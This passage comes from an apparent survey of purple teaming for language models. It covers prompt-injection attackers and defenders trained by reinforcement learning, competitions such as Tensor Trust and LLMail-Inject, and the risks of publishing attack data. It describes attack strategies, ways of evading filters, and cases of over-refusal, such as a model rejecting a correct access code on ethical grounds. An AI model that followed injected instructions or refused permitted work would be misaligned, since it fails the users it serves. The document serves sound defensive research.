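*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues that one model should not play both roles, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted to do so cannot be a safe defender. Training both roles in one model may also weaken the attacker, which can pick up the defender's tendency to refuse. The paper's own method, AdvGame, therefore trains separate attacker and defender models at the same time. Self-RedTeam's results show that a shared model can become more resistant to the usual attacks, but a user who got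 such a model to play its attacker role might still obtain the kind of text it should refuse to write.

AdvGame also drops the zero-sum rule. If the attacker wins whenever the defender gives a bad answer, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting the defender to help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. The judge picks the better of two answers, because language models compare answers more reliably than they give them numerical scores. According to the paper, the resulting defender is more helpful and harder to attack than the original model.

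*CHASE* (2026) also trains both sides by reinforcement learning, without showing the attacker any ready-made jailbreaks. It notes that earlier work on adversarial training consistently found over-refusal. Models learn the surface features of harmful requests and then reject harmless ones that share them. CHASE's own defender did this mostly with fictional framings, so a model trained this way may refuse a playwright's harmless request.

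Safety training can make a model refuse far too many harmless questions. For comparison, the Self-RedTeam paper tested another safety training method, LLM-LAT, on a Llama model. LLM-LAT almost eliminated harmful answers, but the share of harmless test questions that the model answered fell from 92.4 to 0.4 percent.

### A defender who moves first

*MEGA-PT* (Ge and Zhu, 2024) treats purple teaming of computer networks as a *Stackelberg* game, in which the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker responds to it. Red teaming looks for the attacker's best response to a fixed defence, whereas purple teaming looks for the defence that gives the defender the highest payoff once the attacker has made its best response.

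Suppose the furniture shop can make only one repair. The filter lets through 1.5 percent of the old attacks, but 9 percent once attackers have adapted to it. Having an employee approve refunds lets through 3 percent in both cases, because a few false claims fool the employee. A manager who looks only at the old attacks would choose the filter, but one who expects attackers to adapt, as a Stackelberg leader does, would choose employee approval.

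For a small network, software can search a tree of possible moves to find the attacker's best response. But nobody can list every email an attacker might send to the bakery, so a training loop can use only the best attacks its attacker model finds. If that model produces only a few kinds of attack, the defender is trained against a weaker opponent than the one it will face.

### When a better attacker trains a worse defender

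He and colleagues tested whether an attacker that succeeds more often provides better training material. They compared RL-Hammer and PISmith, two existing methods that use reinforcement learning to train a model to write injections. Each attacker trained for 250 steps on 560 task pairs, each made up of a user's task and an attacker's task. On Qwen3-4B, a small, 4-billion-parameter model, PISmith compromised 68.75 percent of the pairs at least once and collected 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer compromised 33.39 percent and collected 4,282. The rates were much closer on Llama-8B, at 27.32 and 25.18 percent.

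He and colleagues then trained copies of both models on each collection and attacked them on 40 task pairs from a different benchmark, AgentDojo. They used three attacks that were not used in the training. One was static, and the other two, TAP and Genetic, are adaptive searches in which an attacker model repeatedly rewrites the injection, for up to about 250 attempts per task pair. The worst-case attack success rate is the highest of the three attacks' success rates, each measured as a share of the 40 pairs.

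Each cell in the table gives the worst-case attack success rate followed by benign utility, the share of 97 unattacked tasks that the agent completed. The last column is for PIPETTE's own attacker. Before training, benign utility was 61.9 percent for Qwen3-4B and 40.2 percent for Llama-8B.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
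| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% / 54.6% | 47.5% / 60.8% | 20.0% / 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% / 49.5% | 12.5% / 53.6% | 2.5% / 58.8% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% / 29.9% | 27.5% / 25.8% | 10.0% / 35.1% |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% / 15.5% | 20.0% / 16.5% | 5.0% / 29.9% |

PISmith attacked both models more successfully than RL-Hammer, but defenders trained with its attacks were more vulnerable in three of the four settings. The difference was largest for Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning, where the worst-case attack success rate was 47.5 percent with PISmith's attacks and 27.5 percent with RL-Hammer's.

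This evidence is weaker than it looks because there were only 40 task pairs. Each pair is worth 2.5 percentage points, so two of the four differences between PISmith and RL-Hammer amount to one pair each, and a third amounts to two pairs. Only the fourth is large, at 20 points (19 pairs against 11), but a 95 percent confidence interval that treats the two results as independent runs from about −1 to 41 points. In that setting, the PISmith-trained agent also completed more ordinary tasks, so some of its vulnerability may come from being less cautious. The study gives good reason to doubt that a higher attack success rate always means better training data, but it does not show that more successful attackers usually produce worse defenders.

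He and colleagues attribute this to *mode collapse*, in which a model that could produce many outputs settles on a few. Suppose an attacker discovers that the bakery's assistant will add "banana" if the email claims the summary is already finished. The quickest way to earn more reward is to make the same claim in every email. The attacker's success rate rises and the training set grows, but the assistant learns to resist only that one trick, even if it sees many wordings of it.

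RL-Hammer and PISmith both have features meant to prevent this, but these features act on the wording of the attacks. RL-Hammer can give a bonus for text that differs from other attacks, and its developers found that the attacker earned the bonus by changing capitalisation, rephrasing sentences or adding irrelevant text at the start. PISmith encourages less predictable word choices, but does so less once attacks begin to succeed, which is when the attacker has found a trick to repeat.

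### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE gives its attacker an extra reward for a successful attack that uses a new strategy. A language model first describes how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Software then turns the descriptions into lists of numbers and finds 32 basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce them, a collection that He and colleagues call a dictionary.

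Another language model then grades how well the strategies in the dictionary explain each new attack. The grade, *E*, runs from 0 for an attack that they don't explain at all to 1 for one that they explain completely. The bonus is

*b* = *A* × (1 − *E*)

A reworded version of an old attack has an *E* close to 1 and gets almost no bonus. A successful attack with an *E* of 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.8. A failed attack gets no bonus, however original it is, because *A* is 0, so the attacker cannot get the bonus by writing nonsense.

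The dictionary has to grow during training, or the attacker could find one new strategy and keep repeating it. PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps and keeps the old strategies, so the attacker cannot earn the bonus again by returning to a strategy it tried earlier.

To check for mode collapse, He and colleagues built similar dictionaries from the attacks of RL-Hammer and PISmith, and measured how well each dictionary explained attacks from an unrelated method. On Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE's score reached about 0.60, while RL-Hammer's levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early steps. On Llama-8B, PIPETTE's score reached 0.77 and RL-Hammer's reached 0.35.

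A language model produces these scores and, as He and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has checked it against human judgement. The same model also assigns the bonus. The worst-case attack success rates are better evidence because AgentDojo's software checks whether an attack succeeded. PIPETTE's attacks produced the most resistant defender in all four settings. But its attacker also compromised more task pairs than the other attackers and collected the most injections (8,299 on Qwen3-4B). It also sampled its attacks differently. He and colleagues therefore do not claim that variety alone explains the improvement.

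### Keeping the agent useful

Llama-8B lost the most benign utility. It completed 39 of the 97 unattacked tasks (40.21 percent) before training and 15 (15.46 percent) after supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks. The fine-tuned model's worst-case attack success rate was only 15 percent, but an agent that completes so few of its user's tasks may also complete few of an attacker's. This would be a bad trade-off for the bakery, since most emails contain no attack.

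He and colleagues suspect that fine-tuned agents become cautious about any text that sounds like an instruction. Honest emails often contain instructions, such as "please confirm by Friday". Supervised fine-tuning shows the agent a correct run but gives no feedback when the agent departs from it. Reinforcement learning gives feedback on the agent's own actions, and it preserved more utility in every setting in the table. However, it gives only one score for a whole run, which doesn't identify the step that went wrong.

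PIPETTE makes two changes to the defender's training. Before each action, the agent must check in writing whether the data it just read contains an instruction and whether its planned action serves the user's task. A judge model rewards it for making these checks.

The other change gives the agent feedback on each *token* (a word or piece of a word) it writes. The developer knows where the injection is during training, so software can calculate how likely each token would have been if the agent had been told to ignore the injection, and how likely if it had been told to obey it. The logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities becomes a small reward or penalty.

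For example, suppose the token "Thursday" in the flour summary has a probability of 0.6 with the hint to ignore the injection and 0.2 with the hint to obey it. The ratio is 3 and its logarithm is about +1.1, so training encourages the token. If "banana" has probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5, the logarithm is about −3.9. PIPETTE subtracts the average from these values and then limits them to between −2 and 2, so that one token cannot dominate the training. A run that gets the delivery date right and then adds "banana" can therefore earn credit for the date and a penalty for "banana". The hints are not available once the agent is in use, because nobody then knows where the injection is.

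He and colleagues tested the changes one at a time on Qwen3-4B, using a static attack on 420 task pairs.

| Training | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Reward for the whole run only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With written checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With written checks and token rewards | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

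The simple reward *U* × (1 − *A*) accounts for nearly all of the fall in attack success. The written checks mainly help the agent finish the user's task despite an attack. Token rewards help the agent complete four more of the 97 tasks without an attack, which raises its utility from slightly below the original level to slightly above it. The test used a static attack, so it does not measure how much each change helps against an attacker who keeps trying.

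### Results under adaptive attack

For the final comparison with PIPETTE, He and colleagues ran the two adaptive searches against three larger or differently trained models. One was trained with Meta-SecAlign and another with SecOPD, both adversarial training methods from other research groups. The third was GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to prioritise some sources of instructions over others.

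Genetic was at least as successful as TAP in every case. The table compares it with the average success of five static attacks.

| Model and defence | Static attacks: success rate | Genetic: success rate | Genetic: utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, no added defence | 13.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-8B, PIPETTE | 0.4% | 2.5% | 30.0% |
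| Qwen3.6-27B, no added defence | 17.7% | 70.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 0.5% | 30.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 0.5% | 5.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's training only | 47.3% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 2.2% | 10.0% | 82.5% |

On Qwen3.6-27B, the defences SecOPD and PIPETTE look equally good against static attacks, but the Genetic attack broke SecOPD on 12 of the 40 task pairs and PIPETTE on 2.

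Part of the gap between the static and adaptive columns comes from the choice of tasks. The static attacks covered 420 task pairs, but running both searches on all of them could take more than 200,000 runs for each row of the table. For the adaptive attacks, He and colleagues therefore chose 40 pairs on which static attacks had already succeeded against an undefended Qwen3-4B. The adaptive rates apply to these tasks, which were known to be vulnerable, and the rates for AgentDojo as a whole could be lower. Defences on the same model can be compared fairly because they all faced the same 40 pairs.

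He and colleagues developed neither Meta-SecAlign nor SecOPD, so these are outside tests of both defences. They did have a rival method to promote, but they used the trained models released by the other groups and took the search prompts unchanged from public software. The results for PIPETTE come from its own developers.

PIPETTE also reduced utility under attack, which is the share of attacked pairs on which the model completes the user's task. Qwen3.6-27B scored 97.5 percent without an added defence. With PIPETTE, it scored 90 percent under Genetic and 87.5 percent under TAP. With SecOPD, it kept more utility but carried out the attacker's task much more often. An agent can complete both tasks in the same run, so utility under attack can be high even when the attacks succeed.

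The comparison with filters confirms a problem from the bakery example. When He and colleagues tested Prompt Guard, the detector from Meta's LlamaFirewall, on Qwen3-4B against the static attack from the previous table, it cut the attack's success rate to 0.2 percent, lower than PIPETTE's 1.4 percent. But the filter discarded whole messages, so the agent completed only 16.2 percent of the users' tasks, compared with 58.1 percent under PIPETTE. Prompt Guard also missed many attacks of another type, which succeeded 31.2 percent of the time.

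### How far the results reach

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. PIPETTE's largest has 27 billion parameters and Self-RedTeam's has 14 billion. Large developers use the same general approach (He and colleagues cite examples from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft), but nobody can infer the effect on a large commercial model from the effect on a small one. Even among the three undefended models in PIPETTE's final comparison, the Genetic attack's success rate ranged from 17.5 to 92.5 percent.

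Some of the "unseen" test tasks also resembled the training tasks. PIPETTE trained on AgentDyn, which extends AgentDojo, one of the two test benchmarks. The individual tasks differ, but both benchmarks include the same tools for email, calendars and banking, and some of the attackers' goals are similar, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The results on the other test benchmark, Agent Security Bench, are somewhat reassuring. With PIPETTE, the average attack success rate there was below 1 percent on Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, but only for static attacks.

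The biggest uncertainty is how well PIPETTE would hold up against a stronger or better-informed attacker. Both of its adaptive searches used a 4-billion-parameter model to write the injections, with no more than about 250 attempts per task pair, and He and colleagues say that a larger budget might do better. Their threat model assumes an attacker who knows how the defence works, but the search prompts contained no instructions about PIPETTE. In the terms from the first section, the tests were therefore iterative-adaptive but not defence-adaptive. A red team that knew about the two written checks would probably start by looking for injections that pass them.

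Self-RedTeam's results suggest that joint training could protect less against a stronger attacker. On Qwen2.5-7B, training reduced the success rate of PAIR, which refines a single prompt, from 30.5 to 18.5 percent. The success rate of X-Teaming, in which GPT-4o plans an attack over several turns, fell only from 88 to 80 percent. The training used single prompts, so the smaller drop could reflect the unfamiliar multi-turn format as well as the better planning.

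None of these tests used human attackers. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), a survey of red teaming, repeats a 2024 finding that people were far better than software at attacks over several turns. Automated attackers may have narrowed the gap in the two years since then, but a small attacker model's low success rate is weak evidence that a patient person would also fail.

PIPETTE also runs its loop only once. Its attacker trains against the original agent, and the agent then trains on the results. Two further searches attack the hardened agent, so the work counts as purple teaming, but no attacker model trains against that agent. This could miss weaknesses that the training itself has introduced. He and colleagues leave further rounds to later work, noting that an attacker model learns from its successes and might have too few against the hardened agent to get started. People who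 attack the agent by hand could supply the first successes.

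## How do shared platforms pass knowledge between attackers and defenders?

Public games and competitions have collected hundreds of thousands of handwritten attacks, far more than most developers could afford to commission. The organisers usually publish the attacks and sometimes the defences. Attackers and defenders can both learn from them, but attackers can often use them sooner.

### Four routes

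On some shared platforms, the same people attack and defend, so an attacker who has tried to protect a password has a good idea of what other defenders will try. A platform can also show defenders the attacks that beat them, so they know what to repair.

When a competition ends, its organisers can release the records, which other researchers then use to train new defences or test existing ones. Filters can also be compared much more fairly when the same contestants attack them under the same rules. If two companies each test their own filter with their own attacks, nobody can tell from the two success rates which filter is better.

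The table compares four platforms. Tensor Trust and Gandalf are online games. SaTML, an academic conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, hosted a competition in 2024. LLMail-Inject is a competition organised mainly by Microsoft.

| Platform | Who writes the defences | What attackers can see | What the organisers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust (2023) | The players | The model's reply, but not the defence | 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences in the first version |
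| SaTML competition (2024) | Competing teams | The chatbot's replies, but not its instructions or filters | 137,063 chats and 44 defences |
| Gandalf, research version (2024) | The company Lakera | The chatbot's replies and a hint about the defence | About 279,000 prompts |
| LLMail-Inject (2024–2025) | The organisers | How each defence works and which steps of an attack succeeded, but not the replies | 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 different prompts |

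The totals count different things. A chat in the SaTML data can contain several messages, and many LLMail-Inject contestants sent the same email to several defences.

### Tensor Trust

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which each player has a bank account guarded by a language model. The player writes an opening text, a secret access code and a closing text. The game accepts this defence only if the model answers "access granted" when it receives the right code. An attacker then writes a message, which the game places between the opening and closing texts. If the model answers "access granted", the attacker steals part of the balance. If it doesn't, the defender earns a small sum.

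Because the model has to accept the right code, a player cannot win by making it refuse everybody.

Players studied the attacks that had robbed them and built the best parts into their own attacks. Seeing a successful attack could also help a player repair the defence, but copying it is quicker. At first, the most popular strategy was simply to ask for access. Over nine weeks, it changed to a particular role-play, and then to a rare piece of text that the model handled strangely. Toyer and colleagues found these trends with software that groups attacks by their vocabulary, and they call the resulting counts very rough.

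They also turned the records into two benchmarks, one of 775 attempts to gain access without the code and one of 569 attempts to make the model reveal it. They included only attacks that worked on at least two of three reference models, so the benchmarks are harder than a random sample of players' attacks. The scores of the 2023 models are now dated, but some reflected the familiar problem of over-refusal. The smaller Llama 2 models resisted many attacks partly because they also refused legitimate requests. One rejected a correct access code on the grounds that it would be unethical to deny someone access because of their answer.

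Some strategies also worked outside the game. ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard all refused to joke about Kim Jong Un when asked directly. Toyer and colleagues adapted three attacks that had already shown promise and tried them on all three chatbots with ten versions of the request. One attack reliably produced a joke from every chatbot, while the other two worked no better than irrelevant text. With more work by hand, the researchers also got dangerous instructions from Bing Chat and from Notion AI, a writing assistant.

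The game's players had attacked a prompt that guarded a bank account, whereas these chatbots refused because of their safety training. A strategy could therefore work against both a different product and a different kind of safeguard. This gives attackers a starting point. It also warns defenders that a weakness found in one product may exist in another, so defenders can test for it before anyone exploits it. The two failures show that neither side can assume a successful attack will work elsewhere, and three attacks are too few to estimate how often it will.

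### The SaTML competition

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest in which teams first defended and then attacked chatbots. The defenders had to protect a six-character secret in a chatbot's instructions. They could add further instructions and use a short Python program and a second language model to edit the chatbot's replies. The organisers tested whether each defended chatbot could still answer ordinary questions, and accepted 44 of the 72 defences.

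The defences then stayed fixed while other teams attacked them. Attackers could practise on each one as much as they liked, with a random secret in place of the real one. When they tried for the real secret, every chat cost them points. A team that found it scored

score = (1050 − 50 × *c* + *b*) × 0.85ⁿ

where *c* is the number of chats the team used, *b* is a bonus of up to 200 points for being among the first to succeed, and *n* is the number of teams that had found the secret by the end. (The part before the bonus could not fall below zero.) A team that succeeded first and needed three chats had 1,100 points before the final multiplication. If no other team succeeded, it kept 935 of them. If 20 teams succeeded in total, it kept only 43. It therefore paid to rehearse an attack thoroughly and to concentrate on defences that few others could break.

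Attackers broke every defence at least once, although they succeeded in only 4 percent of chats. Based on the published percentages, they succeeded in about 7 percent of chats with more than one attacker message, compared with 3 percent of chats with a single message. Part of the difference may be because attackers kept going when a conversation looked promising.

Two of the three prize-winning defence teams, Hestia and WreckTheLine, also won prizes for attacking. Debenedetti and colleagues say that participants often assumed, correctly, that other teams would build defences similar to their own. Practice at defending may therefore have helped them attack, but strong teams might have won in both roles anyway.

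The third winning defence team, RSLLM, ran something like a small purple-team exercise before the attack phase. It started with a naive defence, collected attacks that worked against it and adjusted the instructions and filters in response. Other teams still broke the adjusted defence, which is a good reason to have outsiders attack a defence after its builders have finished.

Attackers also learned from the defences themselves. The most successful attackers worked out exactly how each defence operated, and some could tell from the chatbot's behaviour whether they had the right secret without using up a scored attempt. A developer who adds a filter should therefore check what an attacker can learn from how it reacts.

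### Gandalf

In Gandalf, players try to get a password out of a chatbot whose defences get stronger with each level. Lakera writes all the defences, so players only attack. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn et al., 2025) reports that more than a million people had played and submitted over 40 million prompts and password guesses.

The released data come from a research version with 15,448 players, which ran in October and November 2024. It randomly gave each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks: general chat, summarising text or discussing a limited topic. It also shuffled the order of the three middle levels, whose defences were a check for forbidden words, a check by a second language model, and a long set of defensive instructions. Random assignment makes comparisons fairer because skilled players could not choose the defence they faced.

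Pfister and colleagues use the game to study the trade-off between security and usability. Their formula for the overall value of a defence is

*V* = (1 − λ) × *Q* + λ × *R*

Here *Q* measures security, *R* measures usability, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much usability counts. *Q* can be the share of attackers who fail on every attempt, and *R* can be the share of ordinary users who finish a session without the defence blocking them.

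Suppose the furniture shop has a strict filter that stops 90 percent of attackers and lets 80 percent of customers finish undisturbed. A lenient filter stops 70 percent of attackers and lets 98 percent of customers finish. With λ at 0.5, the two score nearly the same, 0.85 for the strict filter and 0.84 for the lenient one. If the manager gives customers more weight and sets λ at 0.8, the strict filter scores 0.82 and the lenient one 0.92. The formula does not determine λ, so a manager who uses it has to choose a value openly.

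*R* must also be measured carefully. For most defences, usability looked very different when Pfister and colleagues tested with 60 harmless prompts written to look suspicious instead of 1,000 ordinary ones. Defensive instructions could also spoil answers without blocking them. The long set of instructions made the chatbot's answers to harmless questions noticeably shorter, which a count of refusals would not show.

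The first of three strategies that looked promising was to combine different defences. When the researchers sent players' last prompts to all three middle-level defences, only 14.5 percent of the attacks triggered all three, so each defence caught attacks that others missed. Among players who reached the final level, which combined the three defences, between 2.9 and 6.4 percent beat it, depending on the task.

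Another strategy was to give the chatbot a narrower job. Players solved fewer levels on average when it only summarised text or discussed a limited topic. But players of the general version were the least likely to beat the final level. Players had to pass the earlier levels to reach it, so those who did so on a harder task may have been better players.

The last was to end a session after several suspicious messages. Ending it after the third warning would have stopped 75 percent of the attacks that no individual defence had caught, because the players behind them had usually set off warnings earlier. This helps much less if an attacker can start a new session. How much it would disrupt honest users is also uncertain, because Pfister and colleagues had no real customer sessions and assembled artificial ones from unrelated prompts.

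### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that closely resembles the bakery's banana problem. Contestants wrote an email to someone whose assistant summarised the inbox or answered questions about it. They won a level if the assistant sent a message its user had never requested, with the right address and content. In some levels, the assistant first had to find the contestant's email among many others.

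The organisers told contestants how the defences worked. One defence marked the emails so that the model could tell them from the user's request. Three others were designed to detect attacks: a text classifier from Microsoft, a language model used as a judge, and TaskTracker, which compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails. Some levels used all the defences together. Contestants could see whether they had avoided detection and whether the assistant had sent anything, but they could not read its answer.

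The first round ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and had 621 participants. About 3,000 of their 370,724 submissions succeeded, less than 1 percent. Many more partly succeeded. The assistant tried to send an email in 19 percent of cases where a defence detected the attack, but in only 4 percent of cases where none did. Attacks strong enough to influence the assistant were apparently also easier to detect.

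The success rate per submission can be misleading, because teams often worked on one level for a long time and then reused their solution on other levels. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also measured the share of teams that eventually solved each level they attempted. In the scenario where the attacker had to steal a figure from another email, 60 percent of teams beat the text classifier on GPT-4o-mini, 32 percent beat the judge and 17 percent beat all the defences together. Teams that beat the classifier made an average of 89 failed submissions first, compared with 506 for the judge. These averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate the difficulty.

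The strongest combination also raised false alarms. The organisers tested the detectors on 1,000 real emails from Enron, an energy company whose correspondence is public. The judge alone wrongly flagged 5 percent of them, and the detectors together flagged 10 percent. At the combined rate, a bakery that receives 50 legitimate emails a day would have to retrieve about five of them.

### From a contestant's email to another group's defence

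Some LLMail-Inject contestants wrote emails that looked like ordinary requests between colleagues, with no obvious command to a machine. Such attacks are hard for a text classifier to catch because real work emails are full of requests. After the first round, these attacks became useful to defenders.

The organisers had a language model rewrite the judge's instructions using the attacks that had fooled the judge. They also built a blocklist from successful attacks. For each sentence on the list, a language model wrote several paraphrases, and software measured how far each one was in meaning from the original. The system then blocked any new sentence that was no further from the original than the furthest paraphrase. This method can catch a reworded attack, but it may miss one from a person who rewords more cleverly than the paraphrasing model.

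A second round in March and April 2025 included these changes and several others. Nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. That is encouraging, but the second round was shorter, offered less prize money ($6,000 instead of $10,000) and drew about a quarter as many submissions. Because the organisers changed so much at once, they cannot say how much the blocklist or the new judge contributed.

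Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran several detectors on the attacks from both rounds that had made the assistant try to send an email. The table shows the percentage of these attacks that each detector caught.

| Detector | First-round attacks | Second-round attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original version | 60.4 | 42.5 |
| Text classifier, updated version | 67.8 | 48.7 |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1 | 89.6 |
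| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1 | 99.8 |
| Language model judge | 99.4 | 96.5 |

The updated text classifier caught a smaller share of the new attacks than the original had caught of the old ones. Replaying the old attacks would have shown only an improvement, as with the furniture shop's filter. But TaskTracker caught more of the new attacks, so they were not harder for every detector.

Abdelnabi and colleagues then tried the contestants' attacks on Meta SecAlign, another research group's defence, which the PIPETTE researchers had tested on a small model. Thirty-two percent of the attacks succeeded against a 70-billion-parameter version, compared with fewer than 5 percent of those in AgentDojo and another earlier benchmark. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute the gap to the older benchmarks' reliance on a few fixed templates.

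The 32 percent is not comparable with the contest's success rate of under 1 percent, because attacks in the replay had to make the model send an unrequested email but did not have to get past any detectors. The 32 percent also covers attacks of every kind, so the share of the disguised work emails that succeeded is unknown.

Some of the strategies worked on newer models too. GPT-5.4 sorted successful second-round attacks into 12 families and wrote 500 new attacks based on them. Of these, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. The researchers did not try to improve the attacks that failed, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

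The attacks were used only to test Meta SecAlign. For developers who want to train a defence on them, Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting the data by team and by round, so that near-copies of an attack do not end up in both the training and test sets.

### Why attacks are quicker to reuse

Anyone can copy a published attack and try it within minutes, but a defender has to understand the attack, build a defence, check that the defence does not block honest users, and install it. Contestants in LLMail-Inject sent about 6,500 submissions a day in the first round. The organisers then took 38 days to launch the second round with stronger defences, even though they had no real customers.

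Language models make reusing attacks even faster. One prize-winning contestant had a model rewrite a working attack and reported that, with the right prompt, one in 10 to 15 versions succeeded. A stream of new versions is much harder to stop than exact copies, which are easy to block.

Debenedetti and colleagues observe that an attacker can keep trying until a filter fails, while the defender cannot constantly update the filter. Their competition exaggerated this imbalance because its rules barred defenders from changing anything during the attack phase. But a company that notices an attack can close an account or switch off a tool within minutes, even if a proper fix takes weeks.

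The attacker's advantage has other limits. An attack may fail on another product, as two of the three that Toyer and colleagues tried on chatbots did, and it may stop working when a developer replaces the model. A repair to a widely used service protects all its users at once. Defenders can also reuse attacks immediately as tests. The furniture shop's blue team could run the Tensor Trust collection against its assistant and find out within hours where it fails, though fixing the failures would take longer.

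### What games leave out

Software can easily check the goals of these games, such as whether a model wrote "access granted" or sent an email to the right address, so nobody has to judge thousands of answers. But a six-character secret is not much like a customer's medical history, which a chatbot could reveal in a hint or a summary. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that many of their contestants' attacks and defences were designed specifically for six-character strings.

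Players also do what earns points. Soon after Tensor Trust opened, its leading players kept using the same attacks to rob weak accounts. The designers then restricted attacks against lower-ranked players, for example by banning vowels. This encouraged variety, but few real attackers face such restrictions. When Toyer and colleagues looked for real applications to try prompt injection on, they found that a user could usually override the developer's instructions with little effort. Games that reward ingenuity may therefore contain too few of the simple attacks that work in practice.

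The contestants may not resemble real attackers either. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, the second-place team came from the security company Trend Micro and credited its early success to previous work on detecting prompt injections. This is another sign that defending can teach people to attack, but it also means some contestants knew far more than an ordinary fraudster. Contestants also faced no penalty for failed attempts, whereas a real attacker who sends hundreds of suspicious emails risks discovery.

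The winner complained that he could not read the assistant's answers, whereas a real attacker would first test on their own account. In that respect the game was harder than a real attack, so a low success rate could underestimate the danger from someone who can practise in private.

The label "attack" can be wrong, because some contestants sent harmless emails to see how the defences would react. In the first round, a language model that sorted submissions classed 9,452 prompts as containing no injection and 23,911 as unclear. Training a filter to block every submission would therefore teach it to block some ordinary messages.

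### Later uses and newer platforms

Researchers were still testing defences on Tensor Trust in 2026. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on training models to give some sources of instructions priority over others, reports that the collection contains 563,000 attacks. An unmodified Llama 3.1 model resisted only 25.8 percent of the attempts to gain access without the code and 16.7 percent of the attempts to extract it. Players wrote the original attacks against an older model from another company, and the attacks have stayed in use longer than that model.

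The same study shows why Tensor Trust should not be the only test. On XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones, one of the trained models refused 99 percent of the harmful requests but answered only 41 percent of the harmless ones.

Researchers who reuse a benchmark also reuse its mistakes. *Semantic Overlays* (2026), which tests another defence against prompt injection, describes one such mistake in the Tensor Trust benchmark. A player told the model to grant access only to someone who gave Einstein's mass-energy equation followed by the name of the most famous Inca leader, but the access code recorded in the benchmark leaves out the leader. The benchmark therefore counts it as an error when a model follows its instructions and refuses this code.

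Some testing programs have one slot for instructions and one for input, which leaves nowhere to put the closing part of a Tensor Trust defence, so they keep only the defences without one. *Semantic Overlays* found that in 52 of the 165 remaining cases, the access code did not appear in the defence. Two groups can therefore use the same benchmark and still run different tests, so anyone comparing their results needs to know which cases each group kept.

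Newer competitions have collected more attacks against AI agents but shared less. Abdelnabi and colleagues list two that deal with indirect prompt injection. The larger, Agent Red Teaming, recorded 1.8 million attempts, of which about 60,000 succeeded, but its organisers have not released the data. The other, b³, comes from a group that includes several of Gandalf's creators. The group collected 194,331 attacks and published only some of those it considered lower in quality. Outside developers can therefore read how often the agents failed but cannot test their own systems with the attacks that worked best.

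## Does purple teaming pose no risk to users?

Developers run purple-team exercises to protect the people who use their models, so it is tempting to think that the exercises cannot hurt those people. Someone who wanted to defend this view could argue as follows:

1. The testers attack only isolated systems or their own accounts.
2. They use no data from real users.
3. They build a defence against every attack they find.
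4. Users can therefore only gain.

This argument is a reconstruction and does not come from any particular author. Debenedetti and colleagues come fairly close to it when they write that "the risks are very limited" in releasing the attacks from their SaTML competition. However, they mean one dataset with a narrow subject, and they accept that it carries some risk when they say its benefits outweigh its risks.

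The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true, because a new defence can hinder honest users, and attackers may learn about a weakness before everyone has the repair. The argument also has to assume that the defence has no drawbacks for users and that the findings stay secret until every user has the defence. The conclusion also depends on who counts as a user, since an exercise could be harmless to the furniture shop's customers and still harm people who use another shop's assistant, or people who use no assistant at all.

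### Four projects and the premises they support

Toyer and colleagues, who ran the Tensor Trust game, report that players agreed to the publication of their messages when they created an account, and that the researchers' university said the project did not need ethics approval. Before publishing, the researchers informed the makers of the chatbots on which they had tried the players' strategies. They justified naming these products by arguing that anyone could already get jailbreaks from dedicated websites, which kept up with new versions of the models and would be more useful to a real attacker.

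In their data card (a structured description of a dataset) for the SaTML competition, Debenedetti and colleagues warn that people could use the chats to develop stronger attacks or to train models that break deployed defences automatically. Contestants had accepted that the organisers might publish everything they typed, and the organisers report finding no sensitive personal attributes in the data.

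The training methods PAD and PIPETTE need no public participants. In PAD, Zhou and colleagues started the attacks from controversial statements, which can come from existing collections, human experts or another model. The PIPETTE paper has no ethics statement, but in its threat model, He and colleagues assume a developer who trains the agent offline in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that should keep whatever happens inside it from affecting anything outside. The tasks and tools in the sandbox are simulated.

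| Project | Are the tests isolated? | Do they avoid user data? | Does each attack get a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust | Partly. The bank was fictional, but the researchers also attacked live chatbots | No, although the players consented | No. Players could repair their own defences, but the chatbots' makers only received a warning |
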